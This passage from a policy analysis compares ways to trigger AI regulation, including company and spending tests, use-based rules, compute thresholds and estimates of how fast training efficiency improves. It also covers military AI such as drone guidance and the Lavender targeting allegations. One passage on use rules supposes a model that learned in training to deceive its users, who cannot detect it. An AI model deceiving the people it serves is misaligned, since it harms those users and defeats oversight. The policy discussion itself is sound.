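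Another argument for regulating companies is that some dangers don't come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a foreign government might steal a valuable training method. Dozens of small models might work together on a task that none could do alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's own processes fail. By contrast, a medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later.

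*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is more sceptical, and warns against generic tests of company size. Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by number of employees, while a test based on total size could include huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only spending on AI research solves both problems, but it may still miss a developer like DeepSeek, which the report cites as a small organisation with a very influential model.

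The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows what happens when legislators combine a company test with a compute threshold. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 and went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill applies its main duties to two classes of developer:

| Class of developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
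|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk; yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus reviews by a licensed verification organisation |

The spending test for a large developer works out at about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. But a developer must meet both financial tests and must also have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, which appears in the introduced text as 10 × 26. Operations used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning count toward the total, which settles one of the questions that McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models left open.

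In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, praised it for tying coverage to research spending, but spending is only part of the test. A company could spend $5 billion and still be exempt if it kept every model below 10^26. A rich laboratory with no revenue could also be exempt. As under SB 53, a covered company's plan applies only to its models above the 10^26 threshold, so a model like o1-mini would again be left out.

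The bill also lets a new official at the Commerce Department raise the compute and financial thresholds, but not lower them (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The official must review the thresholds at least every two years and aim to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to present such a risk, the official could not add it, and Congress would have to amend the law.

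A company test with no compute condition, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, works well for hosted models, because the company that answers the queries is the one with the duties. It covers a derived model only until a large company publishes the original, and it doesn't cover a specialised model from a small firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they aren't trying to regulate narrow systems, and they don't propose company tests as the only form of AI law.

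### Regulating the use

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act mostly sorted AI systems by purpose. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later. The final Act still treats a system as high-risk if somebody uses it for certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing whom to hire, however little compute its training took.

A rule triggered by use can apply to all three kinds of small-scale use. An employer who ranks job applicants needs the same safeguards whether the ranking comes from a small specialised model, an altered copy of a published model, or a few queries to a hosted chatbot. No compute threshold or company test covers all three. The Act does, however, exempt military uses.

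Use rules can also burden a great many people. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. Because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, the business might have to assess the algorithm's impact. They also say the bill exempted small businesses as users, so the example doesn't quite work, but a larger employer would have had the same problem unless a court read the bill more narrowly.

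Their other objection matters more for catastrophic risks. If a model learned during training to deceive people, its users probably can't detect this, and they may be the ones it deceives. A rule that puts the duty on users then makes the wrong people responsible for preventing the harm. Use rules also depend on users operating openly. A hospital will fill in an impact assessment, but someone who wants to make a poison won't, and criminal law usually applies to that person after the damage is done.

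### Laws with more than one trigger

The EU already combines several of these approaches, because the Commission can designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 operations. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the factors the Commission may consider under Annex XIII of the AI Act include the number of parameters, the size of the training data, energy use, test results and the number of users. One sign of wide reach is at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a model that falls below the numerical thresholds.

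A capability trigger makes it harder to evade the law by distillation. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes a developer whose distilled model is nearly as capable as the original but stays below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The model might still be caught, because Article 51 of the Act also allows regulators to classify a model by "indicators and benchmarks".

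The EU's version and the FRONTIER Act both combine a compute threshold with other tests. The EU's version also covers some models below the threshold, so it can correct for one that is set too high. The FRONTIER Act can't do this because its financial tests only exempt some developers above the threshold.

Hooker would go further and replace the fixed number with a ranking. Each year, regulators would score models on an index of several measures, including tests of the risks they care about, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. They could rank biological models separately from language models. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income and moves as incomes change. A ranking wouldn't go out of date as quickly as a fixed threshold of 10^25. But it would select the same share of models every year, even if all of them were harmless or far more than a tenth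 were dangerous. Regulators would also need information about the models they didn't select, so many more developers would have to report.

A 2026 US executive order left the definition of covered models to the director of the National Security Agency. An intelligence official can use secret evidence and can revise a definition faster than a legislature, but developers can't plan for criteria they haven't seen. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a set of proposals from the advocacy group ARI, says the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

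### A ten-person firm with a dangerous model

Suppose a firm with ten employees trains a model to design molecules for new medicines, and the model is also very good at designing poisons. Training takes 10^21 operations, which one H100 could do in about 29 days for about $1,250 at the rental price used earlier. The firm spends $3 million a year in total.

| Trigger | Is the firm covered? | When would a regulator learn of the model? |
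|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP | No, by a factor of 10,000 | Never |
| AI research spending above $1 billion a year | No, by a factor of more than 300 | Never |
| A dangerous result in a capability test | Yes, if somebody tests the model | After training, if the firm or a tester reports it |
| A regulated use | Yes, if the law lists the use | When the firm sells the model or puts it to use |

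Lowering the thresholds wouldn't help much. Even the 10^22 FLOP approval threshold in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is ten times too high to cover this firm. A spending test low enough to include it would also include a large part of the software industry. The test would also need a different definition of research, because Ball and Ramakrishnan count only research into models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks.

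The EU's power to designate smaller models also wouldn't cover a model that only designs molecules, however dangerous it is. That power applies only to general-purpose models, and the Act's definition, which Cohere quotes, requires them to display "significant generality" and perform many distinct tasks competently.

A capability test would identify the danger, but somebody first has to know that the model exists and think of testing it for poisons. The firm may never run that test, since it wants to make medicines. If it finds the danger, it has the incentive to keep quiet that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

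Gupta and Reddie propose a partial solution to this problem, in which independent researchers build the best systems they can with shared data and hardware, then test them for dangerous abilities. The researchers might discover that 10^21 operations are enough for a model that designs poisons. The government would then know that firms like this one could exist, but it still wouldn't know where to find this one.

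A use rule would probably first apply to the firm when it starts selling the model to drug companies. By then an employee or a thief may already have copied the model. The law would also have to list drug design as a sensitive use, which would add paperwork for every harmless company in the field.

### Why defenders would still begin with compute

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that none of the alternatives can identify a risky model early enough. A developer can estimate compute before a training run starts, whereas test results come too late to protect the weights during the run, and user counts are available only after release.

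Compute is one of the few things a regulator can know in advance. Another is planned spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan include in their trigger. Compute works better when a duty has to apply to one model before it exists, because a compute estimate identifies a particular training run, while a research budget identifies a company.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a stronger claim, that thresholds are the way to identify the most advanced models. It was written when GPT-4 was current, and argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That claim is much harder to defend now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Regulators can still use compute to decide which developers to question, even if it no longer reliably identifies a developer's most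 capable model.

Heim and Koessler call the argument over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because the two serve different purposes. They want more research on combining compute with capability tests and numbers of users. They also see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the count of operations for improvements in training methods.

Combining these triggers could work well for a large developer. Heim and Koessler's two-stage filter could be triggered by a research budget as well as by planned compute, and use rules would apply to the developer's customers. This also answers much of the objection that developers will avoid looking for danger, since they would have a duty to test before anyone knew the result.

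The ten-person firm would never enter this process, because its compute and budget are too small to trigger the first test. A law could instead require a test of every model that designs molecules, whatever its size. But a serious test would probably cost more than the $1,250 the firm spent on training, and university groups would have to pay for it too. The regulator would also still depend on developers to report their own models.

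## How quickly dangerous capability falls below a fixed threshold

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10^26 operations to train. As methods improve, other developers will be able to reach the same ability with less compute. Much of the disagreement over thresholds is about how quickly the compute needed will fall. If it takes ten years to fall to a tenth of the original amount, legislators can set a threshold and revise it occasionally, but if it takes six months, the threshold may be out of date before the law comes into force.

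### Three estimates

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which covered only pre-training and used data from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses updated data and gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for this rate of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The piece is an informal newsletter, and its author contributed to several such estimates.

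A newer estimate is about sixfold. Most tests of AI ability are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of C.

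They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + q

k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and q measures the quality of its methods. Estimating k required models of different sizes built in the same way, and only three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

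The least certain part of this estimate is k, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, because it is based on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold fall, and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it, and their full range for k is 1 to 50. If k were 1, the compute needed would not fall, and a threshold would never go out of date.

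The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty with the 10^24 limit. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher uses a simpler method. He compared models from 2023 to 2025 on a public index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them. In the median trend, the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold a year. In an average that gives more weight to some levels, partly by judgement, it falls 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60.

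The fall in compute along individual lines ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, a very large model from xAI. About a week after its release, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, a gap too large to come from one week's progress in training efficiency. A commenter attributed the post's high results to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so Scher ran the analysis again without them. The average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16, which is a good reason to prefer the median. His overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

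Scher and the commenter disagreed only slightly about how quickly the training compute needed for a given score would fall. In September 2025, the index gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, a score of 65.9. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher predicted that a year later someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a 20-fold fall. The commenter predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall.

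These estimates are not fully independent, because Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI, where Ho works. Fast progress also supports MIRI's case for a low limit, though Scher published his data and code. Epoch's newsletter calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and guesses that progress is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Tenfold is a reasonable working figure, but a law should still make sense if the true rate is threefold or sixtyfold.

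### Catching up is easier than leading

The estimates differ partly because some measure progress at the frontier and others measure catch-up. Progress at the frontier is how much the leading developers' models improve because of better methods. Catch-up is how quickly anyone can reproduce an existing result with less compute.

A follower has the advantage of knowing that the result is possible. It may also know roughly how the leader got there, and it can train on the leader's outputs (distillation). The leader may also have used more compute than it needed, since a company in a hurry can make up for poor methods with more chips. Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify, while Scher included them.

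Scher's choice is better for setting a threshold. Someone who wants a dangerous ability doesn't care whether a model learned it from raw data or by copying a larger model, and a law based on training compute mostly counts the operations in the developer's own training run.

Developers also differ a great deal at any one time, as Epoch AI's figures show:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Epoch Capabilities Index |
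|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP (speculative) | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 within seven months using about a ninetieth of the compute, but most of that difference was between companies, and little of it was due to progress over time. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B just 16 days after Grok 4. It used about a hundredth of Grok 4's compute and scored less than two points lower, well within the margin of error.

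A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but exempted an open-weight model released the same month with about the same measured ability. If an inefficient developer is the first to reach a capability, the threshold may give no warning.

### What each rate does to the line

If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, then

months for a tenfold fall = 12 ÷ log₁₀(r)

| Yearly fall | Source | Months to a tenth | Months to a hundredth | Needed after two years, starting from 10^26 |
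|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and others, 2024 | 25 | 50 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 15 | 31 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10× | Epoch AI's newsletter | 12 | 24 | 10^24 FLOP |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 10 | 20 | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | Under 7 | 13 | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

If an ability first appears at exactly 10^26 operations, a line at 10^26 stops covering later developers as soon as their methods are slightly better than the first developer's, while a line at 10^25 covers them until the compute needed has fallen tenfold. The lower line that Anthropic proposes would therefore cover them for about two years longer at the slowest rate in the table, and under seven months longer at the fastest. If the ability first appears at 10^27, the line at 10^26 lasts for the time in the third column and the line at 10^25 lasts twice as long.

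Most procedures for revising a threshold are too slow to keep up with the fall in the compute needed for a dangerous capability. California has to pass a new law for each change. The FRONTIER Act allows two years between reviews, during which a sixfold yearly fall compounds to 36-fold, and its reviews can only raise the threshold.

The draft treaty also looks more fragile, because it assumed threefold progress a year. Scher's own later estimate is 20-fold. At that rate, a result that takes 16 chips five years to reach today would take them less than five days two years from now. The treaty's restrictions on research are supposed to prevent this, so the 16-chip limit depends heavily on those restrictions working.

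The case for governing only industrial-scale compute relies on a delay before smaller developers catch up, and these rates shorten that delay. The earlier calculation put a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget 3.6 years behind. If methods improve sixfold a year and chip prices fall at the same rate as before, the delay shrinks to about two years, or to about 18 months if methods improve 16-fold a year.

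All of this assumes that improvements help equally at every scale, and they may not. According to Epoch's newsletter, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements behave the same way, progress will reduce the compute needed by a smaller factor at small scales than at large ones. A fall from 10^26 to 10^24 could then be quick and a fall from 10^22 to 10^20 much slower, which would be good news for anyone worried about what can be trained on a single chip. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so this is a long extrapolation.

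### Should the line fall or rise?

A compute threshold has to fall to keep covering a known danger. If it fell tenfold a year from 10^26, it would reach 10^24, the level of the draft treaty's ban, after two years, and 10^22, the treaty's approval threshold, after four. A falling threshold therefore covers more and more people who have nothing to do with the danger. It also can't fall forever, as Barnett's case of the single graphics card shows.

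A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise with the compute they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the threshold would have to rise from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. The paper also reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows such updates but has no formula for them.

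These aims correspond to the access and performance effects that Heim and Pilz describe, and one number can't follow both.

If a threshold triggers testing and reporting, it makes more sense for it to rise with the frontier, because the purpose is to find out about new capabilities early. Models with older dangerous capabilities will then fall below the threshold, and other controls have to deal with them. The threshold for a ban has to fall as dangerous models need less compute to train, because the ban is meant to stop anyone from training one.

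The case for raising the threshold over time has weakened. Epoch's newsletter notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models suggests the same. A threshold that rose automatically with the old trend could end up above the models it was meant to cover. It would be safer to set it each year from the compute used to train the most capable recent models, which could mean lowering it.

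### Why the operation count understates a model

Distillation produces some of the largest savings in compute. Epoch's newsletter gives an early example, DistilBERT, a smaller copy of the language model BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute.

Distillation brings a smaller model closer to its teacher's abilities, but somebody has to train the teacher first. If copying explains most of the fast catch-up, leading developers have some control over it, because they can refuse access to suspected copiers or limit what their models reveal. They have much less control if the main cause is better methods, and the estimates don't establish which it is. Epoch suspects in its newsletter that better training data, including text written by other models, accounts for most of the gains, but it notes that some of the studies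 that found very fast rates tried to exclude distilled models.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that improvements increasingly come from fine-tuning and other work after pre-training, although larger training runs still help. Epoch's newsletter cites an estimate that the early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. According to the newsletter, public data on the work done after pre-training are too poor to show how fast it is improving. The rates in the table therefore probably reflect mostly pre-training.

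Part of the gain from reasoning models comes from longer computation at inference, which training compute totals don't include. Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it used many more tokens to answer. Some of the apparent saving in training was therefore a shift in cost from the developer to the user.

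Scher leaves this cost out of his estimate, arguing that running a model for one harmful task costs little next to what many bad actors can spend. The commenter replied that the cost does matter for tasks at the edge of what models can do. Both may be right for different tasks, but the cost is falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. Cheaper chips and competition between providers account for part of that drop.

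The regimes that Ansari compared in September 2026 impose no duties on inference, and the US state laws, which he didn't cover, also count training operations. He found that, of twenty ways to supervise inference, fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial systems, mostly ones that large providers run for their own purposes. They work reasonably well when the provider cooperates and the user isn't very skilled. Fine-tuning removes the safeguards built into a model, and none of the twenty is adequate against a state that runs its own models.

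### When the weights are free to download

Most people who want a capability will never train a model for it, but they can wait until somebody publishes one. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the best closed ones. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, or about 7 points.

Four months may understate how far open models lag behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. The two estimates can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Better evidence comes from private tests, whose questions developers can't train on. *How far behind are open models* found much the same trend on private and public benchmarks, but the public ones understated the gap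 by almost half. The private tests may overstate it, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

A tenfold fall takes longer than a lag of four to eight months at every rate in the table except the fastest. For most users, then, the decision to publish a model matters more than how much compute the next developer needs.

The current thresholds have little effect on that decision. Epoch's table includes eight open-weight models that five developers released between May 2025 and January 2026, each trained with an estimated 4.0 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24 operations. All eight are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 threshold in US state laws, so no state law would require a report on them.

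Once a model is published, the remaining barrier to running it is hardware, and that barrier is low. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed leading models by a year or less. This is the newest such estimate in *Open-weight models*, Epoch's list of its work, which runs to October 2026. A copy of the text kept by Longterm Wiki puts the lag at 6 to 12 months, using a gaming card that cost under $2,500 and could hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters.

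That delay applies to running such a model. Training one still takes far more than a gaming card. By the standard formula, training a model with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations, or about 1,000 H100s running for a hundred days. A regulator could in principle find a developer of that size, but not everyone who later downloads the model.

### Does an equal score mean equal danger?

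Every figure in this section depends on benchmarks, none of which measures harm. An open model that matches last year's best closed model on an index may still be less useful to someone with bad intentions. Epoch itself warned in August 2025 that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer than the measured one.

A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a test of software repair than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. They also say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Two models with the same score could differ a lot in how well they help with a laboratory procedure or an attack on a computer network. On Epoch's index of cyber skills, open models are six to seven months behind, a longer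 lag than on its general index.

The lag in scores between open and closed models can also understate the danger of open ones. Users can run an open model without a host who can refuse their requests, so it could be more dangerous than a closed model that scores slightly higher. The lag is also irrelevant if a dangerous task needs only modest skill, which many models may have reached long ago.

Testers could settle most of this question by measuring, every year, the least training compute needed to pass a fixed, private test of one dangerous task. They would remove each model's safeguards, fine-tune it as a criminal might, and give every model the same inference budget. Developers would have to disclose their total training compute and what they counted in it, including any larger model they had copied from. A separate test for each danger would show whether the compute needed falls faster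 for some than for others.

If the minimum compute needed for a given task fell threefold a year, legislators could set the threshold at a tenth of the first dangerous model's compute and expect it to hold for about two years. If the minimum fell 60-fold a year, they would have to lower the threshold every few months, and a fixed threshold could do little more than help the government learn that the capability exists.

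## Specialised military AI and the rules that apply to it

Specialised military AI, the example Sastry and colleagues gave, is the clearest case of AI that is dangerous without much training compute, because armies already use small models in combat. Other dangerous models can fall below a compute threshold some years after the first one appears, as training methods improve, but much of the software that guides weapons was far below every threshold from the start. The EU's AI Act also exempts military use, so an army would have nothing to report under it even if its models were enormous.

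### A model that trains overnight

An object detector is a model that finds things in a picture, draws a box around each one and labels it. Farmers use detectors to count animals, and shops use them to watch shelves. The training compute is roughly

operations per image × 3 × number of images × passes through the images

The 3 covers processing the picture and adjusting the parameters, as in the formula for language models. For a mid-sized civilian detector this gives

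(8 × 10^10) × 3 × 118,000 × 500 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP

These inputs match YOLOv8m, a detector that the company Ultralytics published in 2023. Its documentation lists 78.9 billion operations for an image of 640 by 640 pixels. Ultralytics trained it for 500 passes through COCO, a public collection of about 118,000 photographs labelled with 80 kinds of everyday object. The largest detector in the same family needs 257.8 billion operations per image, which brings its training total to about 4.6 × 10^19 operations.

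| Threshold | FLOP | Multiple of the detector's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| US state laws | 10^26 | 7 million |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 700,000 |
| Biological models in the revoked US order | 10^23 | 7,000 |
| Approval under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 700 |

At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 would finish in about ten hours and cost $18 to rent. Detectors often keep a chip less busy than language models do, partly because the chip has to wait for images to load. At a tenth of the speed, the job would take about four days and cost about $180.

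Armies don't publish such figures, and a military detector might need more or larger pictures. But even a thousand times as much compute would be only 1.4 × 10^22 operations, about one seven-hundredth of the European threshold. A developer who starts with a published detector needs much less, because the model already recognises shapes and only has to learn new categories.

Suitable training pictures are probably harder to get than chips. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin that its creators meant for training a detector to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. They don't report that any weapon uses it. A government would learn nothing about such a dataset from a compute rule, though the pictures are better evidence of the project's purpose than the size of the training run is.

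### Drones that follow a target on their own

Running the example detector also takes little computing power. At 30 pictures a second, it performs 2.4 trillion operations per second. According to Gupta and Reddie, Ukraine's military uses models with millions of parameters, at scale, on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots. They estimate that it has about a fourteenth of the computing power of an H200, a data-centre chip with roughly the same peak speed as the H100. That is about 70 trillion operations per second, or about thirty times what the detector needs.

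The paper also loosely describes these models as about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. YOLOv8m has 26 million parameters, so Llama 3.2 3B is only a little over a hundred times larger. The paper's account of Ukraine relies on another publication. Neither point changes the conclusion about compute, but the more important question is what the drones do by themselves.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person intervening in either step. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, whoever activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Many military drones don't fit this definition because a pilot makes both decisions, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

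Much of the AI on Ukrainian attack drones is somewhere in between. The pilot picks a target on a screen, and the software keeps the drone on course for the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so units could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But Bondar drew heavily on interviews with Ukrainian officials and developers, and the figures don't come from a controlled trial.

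Makers mostly give delivery numbers. The German company Helsing said in February 2025 it would produce 6,000 of its HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would supply 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. These figures suggest the technology had moved beyond prototypes, but they don't show how often it worked or how many attacks used it. Makers are also addressing investors. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites an estimate that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024.

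There is less evidence that drones choose their own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, uses AI to search for and select targets, and that the drone contained a Jetson Orin chip. Ukraine is a party to the war, but it had the wreckage, so its claim about the chip is better supported than its claim about how the drone behaves in flight.

The best-known earlier case is from Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces there had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in 2020, and that the drone could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a human target by itself, or that one had killed anyone. The drone's maker, STM, says an operator has to approve each attack.

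By November 2026 it was still unclear how much armies relied on AI to choose and attack targets. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports activists' claim that armed drones able to strike independently had already been used in some conflicts. Anews notes that public information often doesn't reveal how much a person was involved in a particular attack. It is reasonable to conclude that armies use small models widely to follow targets, and probably sometimes to choose them, but nobody outside the armies can give a reliable figure for how often models choose targets.

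### Systems that recommend targets

Other military AI analyses information and suggests what to attack. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to speed up its use of AI, and the project's first tasks included labelling objects in drone video. Google helped until its employees protested in 2018. Chatham House reports that by 2026 several large American technology companies were taking part openly.

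The most detailed allegations about such a system concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, quoted six Israeli intelligence officers who said a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers also said the system had been wrong about 10 per cent of the time in a sample check.

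If both figures applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been listed by mistake, and one officer could have approved every name in about five working weeks. The officers were anonymous, and no outsider has examined the software. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts compare information from several sources.

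Neither account gives Lavender's training compute. A program that scores people from phone and contact records might need even less than an image detector, while one built on a large language model might come from an industrial-scale training run. The Pentagon now uses both kinds of model. Its GenAI.mil platform, launched in December 2025 for 3 million staff, includes models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Chatham House adds that Anthropic's involvement was in doubt after a dispute with the White House over how the government could use its products.

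Ultralytics has no comparable hold over an army that has already downloaded its detector.

### Judgement, error and speed

International humanitarian law, the body of law that protects people in armed conflict, requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage expected. Recognising an object isn't enough to meet these requirements, because a detector's label of "person" or "truck" doesn't show whether the person is trying to surrender or the truck is taking wounded people to hospital. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regards the difficulty of predicting and limiting what autonomous weapons do as a direct problem for these rules.

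Keeping a person in the process may not solve this. If the Lavender officers' account is right, a human approved every target but had too little time to question the machine's output. A law that required only human approval could permit such hurried reviews.

A thousand drones running the same model could all mistake similar tractors for armoured vehicles, whereas one soldier who makes that mistake may attack only one tractor. Even a low error rate can produce a bad list of targets when real targets are rare. For example, a system might examine 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters. If it flags 90 per cent of the fighters and only 1 per cent of the civilians, its list will contain more civilians (990) than fighters (900).

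This software can spread beyond governments more easily because it needs little compute. The UN human rights office warned before the November conference that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them. An armed group would still need aircraft, explosives and people who can make the parts work together, which police and customs officers are more likely to find than a ten-hour training run.

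The speed of autonomous weapons is a danger mainly between states. If two armies let machines respond to each other, an error or a misread movement could start an exchange of fire before a commander understands what is happening. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame with such forces and reported in 2020 that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. One wargame is weak evidence for how governments would behave. The risk also depends on what the weapon can hit. A short-range drone that chases a vehicle is unlikely to start a war, but automated air defences on a contested border might.

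### The case for greater precision

Governments that resist a ban argue that these weapons can reduce harm. The United States told UN talks in 2018 that automation could help forces identify civilians, strike more accurately and make munitions disable themselves. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued for years that a robot can take more risks to avoid a wrongful attack, because it doesn't need to fire first to protect itself and doesn't act from fear or revenge.

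Ukraine gives this argument some support. If Bondar's figures are right, software that holds a chosen target wastes fewer drones, and every drone that loses its link and misses its target endangers people where it falls. Pilots can also work farther from the front. Chatham House says governments hope AI will ease shortages of personnel, which matters a great deal to a country fighting a larger one.

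However, the higher hit rate measures only whether a drone reaches its assigned target, not whether the target was lawful or how many civilians were nearby. The argument for precision is therefore strongest for software that follows a vehicle a pilot has selected, and much weaker for a machine that decides which person to attack. Lower cost could also lead an army to attack more often, which might cancel the benefit of greater accuracy in each attack.

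The claim that autonomous targeting protects civilians is plausible but unproven. Independent investigators could test it by comparing civilian deaths per attack for guided and unguided drones in similar conditions, but they would need flight records that armies treat as secret.

### Why a lower threshold would not help

Low compute is only one reason these systems fall outside AI law. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act also excludes AI systems that public or private organisations sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's recitals explain that national security is a matter for member states and that public international law is a better framework for military AI. The Act applies to any later civilian use of the same system.

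Other AI rules make similar exceptions. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, leaves out national defence. California's SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

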